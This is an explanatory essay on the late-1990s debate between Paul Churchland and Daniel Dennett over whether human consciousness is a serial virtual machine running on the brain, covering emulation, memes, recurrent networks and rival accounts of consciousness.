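# Paul Churchland's "Densmore and Dennett on Virtual Machines and Consciousness" (1999)

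## What did Dennett mean when he called consciousness a virtual machine?

*Densmore and Dennett on Virtual Machines and Consciousness* (1999) is a five-page paper by the philosopher Paul Churchland. It is part of his long argument with fellow philosopher Daniel Dennett over whether human consciousness resembles software. Dennett held that it does. He argued that culture trains the brain to work in a new way, and that this makes human consciousness special. Churchland held that consciousness comes from the brain's own wiring, which humans largely share with other animals.

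The argument began with Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* (1991). Churchland attacked the book's proposal in *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul* (1995, pp. 264–9). Shannon Densmore and Dennett replied with "The Virtues of Virtual Machines" in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* (1999, pp. 747–61), and Churchland answered in the same issue (pp. 763–7). He returned to the subject in "Catching Consciousness in a Recurrent Net" (2002), which he reprinted in *Neurophilosophy at Work* (2007). Dennett answered in "Two Steps Closer on Consciousness" (2006).

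### Serial, parallel and virtual machines

A serial process does one thing at a time, and a parallel process does many things at once. The ordinary computer of 1991 was serial. The brain is parallel, with millions of channels active at the same moment.

Nearly all computers of that time followed a design by the mathematician John von Neumann. A von Neumann machine keeps its program and its data in one memory. It moves an instruction from the memory to a small workspace, executes it, and then fetches the next one. The basic operations are arithmetic, moving numbers, and conditional jumps of the form "if this number is greater than zero, go to that instruction". Dennett says there may be as few as sixteen of these operations or as many as several hundred. Everything has to pass through the workspace one item at a time, a restriction that engineers call the von Neumann bottleneck.

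Such a machine can imitate any other, despite its narrowness. Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose abstract work von Neumann built on, proved that one universal machine can compute whatever any computer can, if it has a description of that computer. The imitated computer is then a virtual machine, which exists because another machine's program or organisation makes that other machine behave like it. A word processor is a familiar example.

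Suppose an old computer (the guest) has an instruction that means "add the number in register 07 to the accumulator", the accumulator being the place where it keeps a running total. A newer computer (the host) can run the old one's programs if it sets aside some of its own memory to stand in for the guest's registers. Say register 07 holds 5 and the accumulator holds 12. To carry out that one guest instruction, the host might have to:

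1. look up how far the guest has got in its program;
2. copy the guest's next instruction out of memory;
3. identify its code as "add" and jump to the routine for adding;
4. fetch the 5;
5. fetch the 12;
6. add them;
7. store 17 as the guest's new total;
8. move the guest's place in its program forward by one.

The guest has taken one step while the host has taken eight. The guest's accumulator went straight from 12 to 17, while the host's workspace held several other values in between. The guest may lack a multiplication instruction even if the host has one, and a bad program can halt the guest while the host keeps running. The guest is still real enough to explain things, since we learn more about why it printed 17 from its program than from the voltages in the host's circuits.

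Dennett's own example is a serial machine simulating a parallel one. To imitate a network ten channels wide, a von Neumann machine computes the ten nodes in a layer one at a time, storing each result, and then uses the ten stored results as input to the next layer. He compares the procedure to knitting. Because the host does one at a time what the simulated network does all at once, the simulation takes at least ten times as long. For a machine a million channels wide, which is how he pictures the brain, it would take at least a million times as long.

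His proposal about consciousness reverses this example, with a parallel brain as the host and a roughly serial machine as the guest. He describes conscious human minds as "more-or-less serial virtual machines" that run inefficiently on a brain that evolved for other purposes.

### From talking to oneself to the Joycean machine

In Dennett's account, the brain has many specialist circuits, and evolution also made it plastic. Experience can change the strengths of the connections between neurons, and enough small changes give the whole brain new habits. Dennett rejects the idea that natural selection went on to wire a von Neumann machine into the left hemisphere, because he thinks it has no biological plausibility.

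The most important of these habits is talking to oneself. Dennett imagines early humans who used a simple language to ask each other for help. One day, one of them asked for help when nobody else was within earshot, heard the question, and answered it. This could be useful because one circuit in the brain may need information held in another circuit that it isn't directly connected to. Speaking aloud sends the information out through the mouth and back in through the ears, creating what Dennett calls a "virtual wire". Later speakers learned to mutter to themselves, and then to talk to themselves silently. Like conversation, this silent talk was slow and limited to one topic at a time.

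Dennett calls this a deliberately oversimplified "Just So" story. It shows only that the habit could have arisen without a major redesign of the brain, not that it did. His closest thing to evidence is an anecdote about split-brain patients, whose hemispheres surgeons have disconnected to treat epilepsy. When a patient feels a pencil with the left hand, the information reaches only the right hemisphere, which cannot speak. Occasionally a patient digs the pencil's point into the palm. Some pain fibres run from the left hand to the left hemisphere, which learns that the object is sharp and starts guessing aloud. The right hemisphere helps by frowning at "pen" and smiling at "pencil". Dennett warns that hopeful researchers may have embellished such stories.

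A trick that one person discovers would normally be lost when that person dies, so Dennett uses memes to explain how this one spread. The zoologist Richard Dawkins coined the word for a unit of culture that people copy from mind to mind, such as a tune, a catch-phrase or a way of making pots. Dennett takes the comparison with genes literally. Evolution by natural selection happens wherever things vary, copy themselves and differ in how many copies they leave, with or without DNA. A meme therefore spreads because it is good at spreading, whether or not it benefits its carriers. He thinks it also follows that the self that lets memes in is not independent of them, because earlier memes have already helped to build it.

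The philosopher Stephen Clark objected that memes, unlike genes, have no identifiable locations and no counterpart to the distinction between hereditary instructions and the bodily traits they produce. In *Living on the Edge* (1993), Dennett answered that these differences were not clearly shortcomings, and that theorists could define both notions for memes if they had reason to. Churchland's 2002 complaints are about how people learn a theory.

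People acquire the new habits from their culture through training, much as a computer acquires a program from a disk. Children learn by imitation, by reward and correction from adults, and, once they have language, by instruction. A child who often hears "Tell me why you are doing that" may begin to ask himself the same thing. Dennett suspects that writing and diagrams also play a large part, because the virtual machine needs more memory than the brain can easily supply. He accepts the awkward consequence that people in societies without writing may run a significantly different class of virtual machine.

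The result is a stream in which one thing happens after another in roughly the same place. Dennett calls it the Joycean machine, after James Joyce, whose novels depict the wandering thoughts that the psychologist William James had called the stream of consciousness. An obvious objection is that a von Neumann machine is not conscious, so there is no reason a Joycean machine should be. Dennett replies that the Joycean machine can perceive its own workings.

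### What the proposal was meant to explain

First, human thought seems sequential when people look inward, even though millions of processes run in the brain at once. Dennett's favourite sign of this is that programmers find a serial computer fairly easy to program, because they can ask themselves what they would do in its place, step by step. When they ask what they would do as a thousand-channel parallel processor, they have no answer.

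Dennett even suggests that the mind resembles a computer partly for historical reasons, since Turing came up with his machine by reflecting on how he himself calculated. This neat point gives only weak support to the comparison, because a mathematician doing a rigorous computation is thinking at his most orderly. Dennett himself describes the Turing machine as a drastic simplification of a stream of consciousness that also contains images, hunches and reminders.

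The proposal is better at explaining the odd weaknesses of conscious thinking. Adding two ten-digit numbers is very hard in one's head but easy with pencil and paper. Dennett quotes the political scientist Howard Margolis, who observed that people can rarely keep their attention on one problem for more than a few tens of seconds, so they alternate between mulling it over and telling themselves what they have worked out so far. A computer doesn't need this rehearsal because its memory is fast and reliable, but a brain working a little like a computer has to rely on repetition, rhyme and vivid association. Dennett thinks that even pacing and head-scratching may help, or may be left over from something that once did.

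Dennett also tries to answer the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's question of why talking to yourself should do any good, when you can only tell yourself what you already know. He borrows Plato's image of the mind as an aviary, where owning the birds is easy but getting the right one to come when called is hard. For Dennett, inner speech is a set of learned ways of calling. It can also support long projects, because people can use it to remind and exhort themselves. He credits the psychologist Julian Jaynes with the argument that agriculture and large building works depended on this. Dennett allows that some features of consciousness may have no use and persist only because they are good at getting copied.

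### The multiple drafts model

The virtual machine is one half of Dennett's theory. The other half, the multiple drafts model, describes the brain processes beneath it. In this model, many processes interpret events in parallel, and there is no central place where consciousness happens. Dennett uses it to argue against what he calls the Cartesian Theater, an inner stage where everything comes together for a single observer.

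Dennett's main example is an experiment by the psychologists Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau (1976). A red spot flashes, and a fifth of a second later a green spot flashes a little way off. Subjects report one spot that moves across and turns green about halfway. The brain had no way to predict the second colour, so it must have added the colour change after the second flash. One explanation is that the brain delayed conscious experience of the spots until it had finished editing. The other is that the subject was first conscious of two separate spots, and the brain immediately rewrote the memory. Dennett argues that no report, reaction time or brain scan could decide between them, because both explanations give the same account of what the brain did and when. They differ only on whether the editing came before or after the moment of consciousness.

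A critic may say that a difference might be real even if nobody can detect it. Dennett answers that it could be real only if the brain had a finish line that contents cross as they become conscious, and almost every theorist denies that there is such a line. Dennett and Kinsbourne made the same case in a joint paper on the timing of experience, arguing that the brain events that pick out different contents are spread over both space and time.

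If so, it is puzzling that conscious life seems so orderly and that people can carry out plans that take years. Dennett's explanation is the Joycean machine, in which control passes from one coalition of specialist circuits to another and learned habits keep the succession orderly. He says that the machine creates a "virtual captain" without giving any circuit lasting command. In the terms of the earlier example, the single file describes the guest and the many drafts describe the host. The two descriptions also apply at different time scales. Someone silently rehearsing a sentence can say which word came first, but when two events are a fifth of a second apart, there may be no answer to which was conscious first.

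### What Dennett did not claim

Dennett does not claim that the brain is a serial computer. A stored-program computer has a fixed machine language, and Dennett writes that "a human brain is no such thing". Two brains almost certainly have different systems of connections, so nobody can copy a program from one to the other. The brain also has no passive memory separate from a central processor. Instead of a strict cycle of fetching and executing instructions, Dennett expects loose chains of association that lead to useful results somewhat more often than chance would.

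Dennett is left with a wide sense of "virtual machine", and he admits in a footnote that purists may object to it. For him, a mime who moves exactly as if his arm were in plaster has a virtual cast. A virtual machine in this sense requires only a pattern of dispositions imposed on something flexible enough to hold it. Churchland argued in 2002 that this stretches the computing terms until they are only metaphors. Dennett lent that view some support in *Intuition Pumps*, a chapter on the website Edge, when he called the idea of consciousness as a virtual machine "a nice intuition pump", his term for a story that gets people to see something, as opposed to an argument. Still, in the 1991 book he makes claims that could be false: that human consciousness is too recent to be innate wiring, that it is largely a product of culture, and that it depends on connection settings too fine for an anatomist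 to recognise.

### Common ground

Dennett and Churchland are both materialists, who hold that the mind is nothing more than the physical brain and what it does. In 2006 Dennett wrote that they were interested in the same phenomena and the same empirical theories, "differing only over where the main chance lies for progress". He had earlier called his own view a version of functionalist materialism. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of.

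In a 2002 essay, Churchland wrote that he and Dennett both identify conscious states by their "dynamical profile", meaning what a state does in the system, such as whether it can hold attention or stay in short-term memory. Many other theories identify conscious states by their subject matter, for instance as representations of the creature's own body or mind. Churchland thought this put him and Dennett in a small minority, even among materialists. He wanted to keep their shared approach but drop the virtual machine, because he thought the brain's hardware could already do what Dennett attributed to software.

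## Can a brain run a virtual machine?

Churchland first criticised Dennett's proposal in *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul*, an introduction to neural networks for general readers. According to Yee's (1996) review, the book starts with simple vector coding and works up to recurrent networks that can recognise and control causal processes. In vector coding, an activation vector lists the activity levels across a group of neurons at one moment. In a recurrent network, later activity feeds back, so what the network has just done affects how it handles what comes next. Churchland sketched a rival explanation of consciousness in terms of such networks (pp. 208–26) before he turned to Dennett's.

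The arguments below come from Churchland's *Catching Consciousness in a Recurrent Net* and Dennett's 2006 reply. The 1999 papers by Dennett and Densmore and by Churchland may not contain them in the same form. Gabriel de Hollanda summarised Dennett's reply in a Brazilian master's thesis, *Cautious Reductionist or Scientificist Usurper?* (2006), in the chapter *Objeções contra software e memes* ("Objections to software and memes").

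### Loading a program into a brain

Churchland begins with a point Dennett accepts, that the brain is not itself a von Neumann machine. The brain stores its general knowledge of the world in the strengths of its roughly 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic connections, which change slowly, and represents what it is perceiving or thinking at the moment in the activity of its 10<sup>11</sup> neurons. Neither the connection strengths nor the activity is a list of instructions for a processor to fetch.

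Dennett explains how the brain became a virtual von Neumann machine by supposing that it loaded software, but in Churchland's view only something that is already a von Neumann machine can load software. For this reason, Churchland says he cannot find a reading of the proposal that is "both nonmetaphorical and true".

According to Hollanda, Dennett replies that training a network is like installing software. A recurrent network can acquire many skills, but it needs specific training for each one, just as a computer needs specific software. Dennett complains that Churchland assumes the two cases differ without explaining what is wrong with treating them alike.

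Churchland is right that brains don't load programs as computers do. Installing a program means copying a file exactly, usually in seconds, and the same file works on any machine of the right type. Training changes a network's connections gradually, and Dennett had already accepted in 1991 that nobody can copy the result from one brain to another. Dennett invited the complaint with his own comparison to a disk.

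But Churchland's argument depends on a stronger premise, that only a machine with stored programs can be reorganised to work like a different machine. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, counts against this. It originally had no stored program, and its operators programmed it for each new problem by plugging in cables and setting switches. Changing the connections in a brain is closer to replugging ENIAC than to copying a file. Churchland's objection defeats the idea of a download, but not the claim that training can give a brain a new, more serial way of working.

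### Can anyone download a hardware design?

Churchland's next objection concerns the von Neumann machine that the brain is supposed to have loaded. Such a machine is a general-purpose organisation of hardware, not a special-purpose piece of software like a word processor. He concludes that it is a mistake to talk of programming any machine, including a brain, to simulate one.

As a general claim this is wrong. The old computer that printed 17 in the earlier example was hardware, and the newer computer imitated it by running a program. This is close to what "virtual machine" first meant. According to the computing magazine ACM Queue, the term began in the 1960s as a name for software that looked like a computer's hardware. People install a program that makes the host behave as the hardware design prescribes; they don't install the design itself. Churchland's premise is true, but his conclusion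 doesn't follow from it.

Some neural networks can emulate a von Neumann machine, although a defender of Churchland could say that only a digital computer can. Churchland puts a feedforward network's potential for simulating one at zero, because its signals travel only from input towards output and it cannot carry out a procedure that keeps reusing its own earlier results. He allows that recurrent networks escape this limit. In the early 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network with a fixed, finite number of simple neurons can simulate any Turing machine. Such a network can therefore simulate any von Neumann machine, since a Turing machine can.

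Their method stores a memory of any length in the activity level of a single neuron. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, and its tape is equivalent to two stacks, one for the symbols on each side of the reading head. A stack is a list that the machine can read, add to or remove from only at the top. If the digits on a stack are b<sub>1</sub> (the top one), b<sub>2</sub>, b<sub>3</sub> and so on, each of them 0 or 1, the neuron's activity is

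q = (2b<sub>1</sub> + 1)/4 + (2b<sub>2</sub> + 1)/16 + (2b<sub>3</sub> + 1)/64 + …

A stack with 1 on top and 0 beneath it gives q = 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. The neurons in the proof are simple. Each one adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, except that it outputs 0 if the total is below 0 and 1 if the total is above 1. They handle the stack as follows:

- To read the top digit, a neuron computes 4q − 2. Here that is 5/4, so it outputs 1. If the top digit were 0, q would be less than 1/2 and the output would be 0.
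- To remove a 1 from the top, the network computes 4q − 3. The result is 1/4, the code for a stack that holds only a 0. (To remove a 0 it would compute 4q − 1.)
- To add a digit, the network divides q by 4 and then adds 1/4 for a 0 or 3/4 for a 1.

Other neurons keep track of the Turing machine's current state and select the operation.

The proof assumes that activity levels can be infinitely precise, since every extra digit on the stack needs two more binary places. Real neurons are noisy, so a single neuron could store very few digits this way. But real computers have finite memories too, and a large network can spread a finite memory over many neurons. A more serious limitation is that Siegelmann and Sontag chose the connection strengths themselves, so they showed that a suitable network exists but not that a brain could learn to be one.

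In a simpler demonstration, a patient person with a pencil, paper and the old computer's manual emulates a von Neumann machine by working through its program one instruction at a time. The paper supplies the reliable memory that the brain lacks. However, the person was conscious before starting, so the emulation cannot be what produces consciousness.

Dennett proposes a much looser virtual machine, made of habits, and says in the 2006 reply that it runs on a recurrent network. The hardware objection therefore fails. However, a proof about what networks can do would not show whether human brains really acquire such a machine.

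### Real adders and virtual adders

Churchland also points to recurrent networks that researchers have trained. Garrison Cottrell and Fu-Sheng Tsung (1993) taught such networks to add multi-digit numbers, and Jeffrey Elman (1992) taught one to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a very simple language. Churchland says these are literal adders and parsers, not virtual ones, because no separate program is running on a universal machine.

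A simplified, hypothetical network receives the sum 47 + 38 one column of digits at a time, starting from the right. Its internal activity begins in one region of possible patterns, A, and can also settle in another region, B.

| Column | Described as a network | Described as a program |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Patterns for 7 and 8 arrive while the activity is in A. The network produces the pattern for 5, and its activity moves to B. | The carry is 0. Add 7 + 8 + 0 to get 15. Write 5 and set the carry to 1. |
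| Left | Patterns for 4 and 3 arrive while the activity is in B. The network produces the pattern for 8, and its activity returns to A. | The carry is 1. Add 4 + 3 + 1 to get 8. Write 8 and set the carry to 0. |

The answer is 85. The connections stay the same, and only the activity changes. If the sum had been 47 + 32, the left column would still have contained 4 and 3, but the network would have produced a 7 there, because 7 + 2 leaves nothing to carry. The network therefore holds the carry in the activity that remains from the previous column.

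Both descriptions are true of the same network. We would use the network description to find out how the carry gets from one column to the next, or what would happen if some of the neurons died. The program description is much better for predicting the answer to a sum that nobody has tried, provided the network has learned the procedure rather than just memorised examples.

Dennett contrasts the trained network with a pocket calculator. The calculator can only calculate, so it makes sense to call it a literal calculator. A general-purpose computer running an arithmetic program is a virtual calculator. A network that has learned to add could have learned something else, so Dennett thinks it belongs with the computer. In Hollanda's account, he wonders what Churchland could possibly call a virtual adder if this network isn't one.

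Churchland and Dennett don't disagree about what the network does, and this part of their dispute is mostly about the word "virtual". A virtual adder really adds, and a computer's calculator program gives the same answer as a pocket calculator. "Virtual" describes only where the ability came from, so it isn't the opposite of "literal". Churchland keeps the word for programs running on a universal machine, while Dennett uses it for any skill that flexible hardware acquires. "Virtual machines" was still among the keywords of Dennett's *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness* (2018).

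The adder is a poor example of a virtual machine. According to ACM Queue, programmers can write software for a virtual machine, however the term is defined. The adder accepts digits but not instructions. Someone who can follow a written recipe comes closer, because they can also follow a different one.

Churchland and Dennett disagree about more than words. Churchland says that a recurrent network can recognise and produce sequences "right out of the box", so it needs no program from culture. Dennett replies that this is trivial, since any machine can do only what its hardware makes possible, and that Churchland begs the question by crediting everything a recurrent network does to its hardware. The reply has some force, because Churchland himself says that the sequences a network comes to specialise in depend on what it encounters while learning.

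But Churchland's point about recurrence isn't trivial. A feedforward network that receives one column at a time can't learn to carry, however much it is trained. It is still an open question whether growing up among moving objects and other creatures is enough training for a human stream of thought, as Churchland holds, or whether it also takes language and the habit of questioning oneself, as Dennett holds.

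### Circuits, courts and the Stroop effect

Dennett also argues more generally that Churchland fails to find virtual machines in networks because he looks at them too closely. A computer's flip-flops, small circuits that each store one binary digit, work the same way whether the computer is running Word or InDesign. Someone who examined them one by one would never discover which program was running, and might conclude that there was no program. Similarly, a court of law consists of particles, and the laws that govern particles have nothing to do with constitutions, but it would be silly to conclude that courts don't follow constitutions.

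Dennett isn't suggesting that programs are something over and above the physical machine. A being with unlimited power to calculate could predict everything a computer does from its voltages. People can't, so they also need to describe the computer in terms of programs.

Churchland had reasons to distrust high-level descriptions. In "Functionalism at Forty" (2005), he rejected the idea that psychology can find its own laws without much help from neuroscience. He pointed out that no process in the brain runs faster than perhaps 100 cycles per second, while a desktop computer of the time ran at a billion. Yet programs written to imitate human thinking took minutes or hours to do tasks that a brain finishes in a fraction of a second. He explained the difference by the brain's parallel design, in which trillions of connections work at once. A researcher who asked only which function the brain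 computes, and not how, would have missed this design.

This is a good reason to study the hardware, but we still need higher-level descriptions. Churchland uses them himself when he writes about attention and short-term memory. Dennett's argument succeeds against anyone who says that a brain can't be running a program because its neurons show no sign of one, but it doesn't show that brains run the particular program he has in mind. To show that, he needs some human behaviour that the program explains.

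Dennett's example is the Stroop effect. People see the names of colours printed in ink of a different colour, such as the word "green" in red ink, and have to say the ink's colour. This is hard for people who can read, because the word's meaning interferes, but not for people who can't. Dennett says that only the readers have a virtual machine for reading English. Churchland could instead describe all the tiny differences between the two groups' neural connections, but that description would be far too long to explain anything. If he found another short description, he and Dennett would differ only in vocabulary.

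The example does show that culture can reorganise how a brain handles what it sees, so thoroughly that readers can't switch the new skill off when it is a nuisance. But "they have learned to read" explains the result just as briefly. Churchland's networks would also lead us to expect it, because learned connections act on whatever reaches them. The idea of a virtual machine would add to the explanation only if it predicted something that "they have learned to read" doesn't.

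The Stroop effect also fits poorly with the idea of a serial machine. A von Neumann machine instructed to name the ink colour would not need to start its reading program. People have difficulty because their brains process the word and the colour at the same time. People who can't read are also conscious, so the example supports describing skills such as reading as software, but not describing consciousness that way.

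### Memes, viruses and theories

Dennett relies on memes to carry the virtual machine from one brain to another. Churchland, in his 2002 essay, took Dawkins to be comparing ideas to viruses that invade brains and spread to new ones. He thought this comparison was better than earlier attempts to treat theories as genes or bodily traits. He allowed that it works quite well for computer programs, which can load in seconds and copy themselves, but denied that it works for scientific theories.

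Churchland objects that a virus is an individual physical object with a location, whereas a theory is at most an abstract pattern in a brain. Dennett answers with a story about Al and Barb, who have a child without sex. Technicians sequence their genomes, a computer shuffles the two sequences as nature would and combines them in a file, and a laboratory builds an embryo's DNA from the file. Al and Barb are clearly the biological parents, though none of their own DNA went into the child. Dennett concludes that genes are also information, which the physical DNA merely carries. This is a good answer, since abstract things can evidently be copied and inherited.

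Churchland also says that theories, unlike viruses, contain no mechanism for copying themselves. Dennett is clearly right that viruses don't really have one either, because a virus can reproduce only by using the machinery of the cell it invades, much as a meme uses a brain.

Dennett does less well with Churchland's remark that a person may have a million copies of a cold virus but never more than one of Einstein's theory of gravity. He replies that people do copy an idea whenever they rehearse or apply it. He says he can't solve a Rubik's cube without plenty of practice, and the longer he goes without practicing, the harder it gets, as if a family of ideas were dying out. But practice could be strengthening a single memory, which would explain his example just as well, so the example is no evidence that anything has multiplied.

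The most instructive disagreement is about how long learning takes. A virus enters the body at a definite time and place, but a theory can take months or years to master because the brain has to readjust an enormous number of connections. Churchland imagines an unprepared physics student who takes the final examination with a perfect copy of Newton's laws on a crib sheet and still fails, because copying the laws is easy but doesn't bring an understanding of them. Dennett replies that theories are unusually clumsy memes. Slang, film clichés and catchy songs are much more common, and people pick them up almost at once.

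Dennett's account of memes is right about songs, but his theory of consciousness also needs it to cover the habits that make up the Joycean machine. These include language, self-questioning and keeping hold of a long train of thought. Children take years to acquire them, which makes them more like physics than a catch-phrase. Dennett could say that each habit is made of many small memes that spread easily by themselves, but he would still have to explain how a brain assembles them into a working whole. As Churchland says, a proper account of how theories replicate would have to be a whole theory of how the brain learns.

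Churchland adds that a brain needs theories to function at all, whereas a cell is perfectly healthy without viruses. This counts against picturing ideas as hostile invaders, but not against memes in general, since Dennett allows that some memes benefit their hosts. A more damaging complaint is that the comparison, even if we accept it, doesn't explain where theories come from, how people judge between them, or how evidence changes them.

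Dennett could give up the theory of memes and keep his account of the virtual machine. Parents could pass on the habit of talking to oneself by teaching and example, whether or not the habit tended to spread for its own benefit. He would lose his explanation of why the habit might have spread even if it was useless, but he could still hold that human consciousness is largely a product of culture.

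## How does Churchland explain consciousness instead?

Dennett argued in 1991 that a Joycean machine is conscious and a real von Neumann machine isn't because only the Joycean machine perceives its own workings. Engineers give a computer such efficient internal links that it never needs to do this. The brain lacked those links, so it came to follow its own activity with much of the same equipment that it uses to perceive the outside world.

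Churchland replied in 2002 that this is true but explains nothing. A video camera represents a scene, but nobody thinks it is conscious. We want to know why some of the representations in a person's visual system are conscious when the camera's aren't. Pointing a second camera at the first one's circuits would only give us more representations to explain.

He added that a lot of self-monitoring is unconscious. People are rarely aware of the nervous system constantly tracking hormones, temperature and metabolism. Counting only the brain's representations of itself would not save the self-perception view. It would leave out hunger and pain, which are about the body, and the sound of a whistling kettle, which is about the outside world. It would also include the many unconscious processes by which the brain keeps track of itself. Churchland was criticizing his own earlier position as well as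 Dennett's, since he had defended a version of the self-perception view in his book *Matter and Consciousness*.

The objection works if Dennett meant that self-perception itself is what makes a machine conscious. But he could have meant that self-perception matters because of what it lets the machine do, such as remember and correct a train of thought. Dennett came close to this view in *Are We Explaining Consciousness Yet?*, which he wrote in 2000. He compared consciousness to fame and argued that a content's availability throughout the brain is consciousness, not the cause of some further condition. That would explain consciousness by availability rather than self-perception, which is what Churchland wanted Dennett to say.

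Churchland defined a conscious representation by its dynamical profile, which consists of four activities. The brain focuses attention on some sensory input, tries out interpretations of it, holds the result in short-term memory, and uses it to update a running story about the world. A representation that takes part in all four is presumably conscious, whatever it is about. Churchland saw that attention and memory might be as mysterious as consciousness, so he tried to explain them with recurrent networks.

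### Patterns, categories and feedback

Colour vision provides a simple example of an activation vector. The eye has three types of cone cell, which respond mainly to red, green and blue light. If their activity levels are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, those three numbers locate the colour as a point in a three-dimensional space, where similar colours lie close together. A layer of a thousand neurons has a thousand-dimensional space of possible activation patterns.

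Training divides this space into regions. A network that has learned to recognise faces responds to them with patterns in one region and to other things with patterns elsewhere. The centre of a region corresponds to a typical example, or prototype. A half-hidden face tends to produce a pattern near the prototype for faces, so the network in effect fills in the missing half. A feedforward network can do this, but after training it always responds to the same picture in the same way.

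A recurrent network doesn't, because its earlier activity affects its response. Churchland explained this in words and diagrams. The usual equation is

h(t) = f(Wx(t) + Uh(t−1) + b)

where:

- x(t) is the activation vector that arrives from the senses at moment t;
- h(t) is the activation vector of the layer that receives it, and h(t−1) is that layer's vector one moment earlier;
- W contains the strengths of the connections from the input, and U the strengths of the feedback connections;
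- b is a constant for each neuron that makes it more or less ready to respond;
- f is the rule that turns a neuron's total input into its activity, usually keeping it within limits.

The equation uses the same principle as Churchland's diagram, except that the layer's feedback returns to it directly instead of passing through a higher layer first.

Suppose the layer has one neuron, with an input connection of 1 and a feedback connection of 0.8. For simplicity, b is 0 and f leaves the total unchanged.

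| Moment | Input | Activity with feedback | Activity without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 + 0.8 × 0.64 = 1.512 | 1 |

At moments 2 and 3, the neuron with feedback still carries a trace of an input that has ended. At moment 4, it responds differently to the same input because of what came before.

### What feedback could explain

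The fading trace is a very simple short-term memory. Churchland says that in a larger network, a pattern can sustain itself for many cycles until another pattern displaces it, so how long the network remembers something depends on what is being remembered.

In Churchland's account, feedback could also direct attention and switch between rival interpretations of the same input. For example, a well-known drawing looks like either a vase or two faces. Its lines might activate the network's "vase" and "faces" patterns equally, at 0.5 each. If feedback from a higher layer adds 0.2 to "faces", the network sees faces. If the feedback then shifts to "vase", the network sees a vase, although the drawing hasn't changed.

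A network also needs feedback to represent sequences, just as the adding network needed it to carry. A single snapshot of a ball in mid-air doesn't show whether the ball is rising or falling, but a network can distinguish the two by using activity left over from the previous snapshot. A recurrent network can learn to represent a bounce, or the gait of a running predator, as a path through its space of possible activity patterns instead of a single point.

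If the input x(t) is zero, the feedback term alone can keep the network active. Churchland suggests that this makes daydreaming and dreaming possible. The one-neuron network couldn't dream, since its activity would fall to about a tenth of its starting level after ten moments without input. A dreaming network needs stronger feedback and a rule f that stops the activity from growing without limit.

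Churchland also thought it "tempting" to explain deep, dreamless sleep as the shutdown of the recurrent pathways. The feedforward pathways would keep working, which is why a baby's cry or a scratching at the window can still wake someone.

The explanations of memory and sequences are the most convincing, because they follow almost directly from the equation. The explanation of attention is less complete. Feedback can favour one category over another, but Churchland says little about what makes the higher layers favour the right one. The explanation of sleep is a guess about which pathways become inactive.

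### Seven features and a circuit in the thalamus

Churchland's 1995 book listed seven features that a theory of consciousness should explain. Harnad (1995) summarised them in *What Thoughts Are Made Of*: consciousness involves short-term memory, doesn't depend on sensory input, has steerable attention, can interpret the same thing in different ways, disappears in deep sleep, returns in dreams, and combines the senses in one experience. Recurrence in general might account for the first six, but Churchland proposed a particular circuit to explain the unity of experience.

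The circuit centres on the intralaminar nucleus, part of the thalamus, deep in the brain. O'Brien and Opie (1998), in *The disunity of consciousness*, explain that this nucleus sends connections to every area of the cerebral hemispheres and receives others back. Churchland tentatively suggested that a representation is conscious if and only if it lies within this loop. Sights and sounds would pass through the same bottleneck, which would represent them together.

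O'Brien and Opie think experience has no such unity to explain. They describe a woman who could no longer see movement after damage to her visual cortex. Tea looked frozen as she poured it, so she didn't know when to stop. She could still hear and feel movement, and the rest of her sight seemed normal. They conclude that many separate mechanisms each make their own contents conscious, like the tracks of a multi-track recording.

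They admit that Churchland could answer that information about movement never reached the loop. They prefer their own explanation because it needs no extra mechanism, which is reasonable but doesn't refute Churchland. They also count Dennett as being on their side because of his multiple drafts model. The 1995 proposal's single bottleneck in the thalamus sounds rather like the Cartesian Theater that Dennett rejected, so on this point that proposal is further from his view than the general talk of recurrence in 2002.

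### Animals and the age of consciousness

If consciousness comes from recurrent wiring, it can't be unique to humans, because other animals have the same kind of wiring. Churchland says this wiring produces consciousness in animals "just as surely and just as vividly" as in people. He thinks culture has changed what humans are conscious of, by giving them new concepts and so new ways to perceive and act, but didn't create consciousness.

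Churchland gives two very different dates for the origin of consciousness on the last page of the 2002 essay. He first says that conscious cognition has presumably existed for at least fifty million years, and then that animals have had the relevant profile since at least the early Jurassic, which began about 200 million years ago. The dates don't strictly contradict each other, since both are minimums, but he doesn't give evidence for either. Both are far earlier than the date he attributes to Dennett, which is tens of thousands of years ago.

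O'Brien and Opie point out that Dennett often wrote "human consciousness" when he discussed the serial Joycean machine, which suggests that he meant only the part of experience involved in thinking with symbols. On that reading, a dog could see and feel pain without having a human stream of thought. If he meant all experience, he might seem to deny that animals are conscious, because an animal without language has no Joycean machine.

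Churchland and Dennett would still disagree about what makes humans different. Churchland thinks humans differ mainly in what they are conscious of, while Dennett thinks culture has reorganised how the human mind works. Evidence that dogs feel pain would not settle this disagreement, since both views could allow it. The brain wiring that animals share with humans proves that they are conscious only if that kind of wiring is enough for consciousness.

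### Is feedback enough?

A thermostat turns on the heating, and when the room warms up, it turns the heating off. It has feedback, but Harnad doubts that it is conscious of heat, and he says the same of any recurrent network. The single neuron in the table also has feedback and a little memory.

Churchland can fairly reply that neither has the full profile, which includes attention, rival interpretations and a running account of the world. But then recurrence is only one ingredient of consciousness. Wolters and Phaf (1999), in *Constructing consciousness*, also trace experience to recurrent networks, but they argue that a stable state in such a network may be necessary but not sufficient for consciousness.

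Harnad also complains that Churchland reads too much into a few toy networks. In Times Higher Education's *A motor to defy the mechanic* (1995), the physicist Brian Josephson gives the example of Elman's grammar network, which had a vocabulary of only 21 words and needed 10,000 sentences to learn about a dozen rules. Networks have since learned vastly more language, so their size is no longer a good objection. But Harnad also worried about how the networks are described. Calling it "attention" when feedback favours one category doesn't show that the network attends to anything as a person does.

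Josephson's deeper objection, which he shared with the philosopher John Searle, was that no account of neurons will explain why pain feels the way it does. The philosopher Colin McGinn made a similar point in The New York Review of Books in June 1999. He argued that once we know how water molecules bond, nothing about the liquidity of water remains to be explained. But we can know which neurons fire when someone sees red and still have no idea why firing neurons should produce an experience when kidney cells don't.

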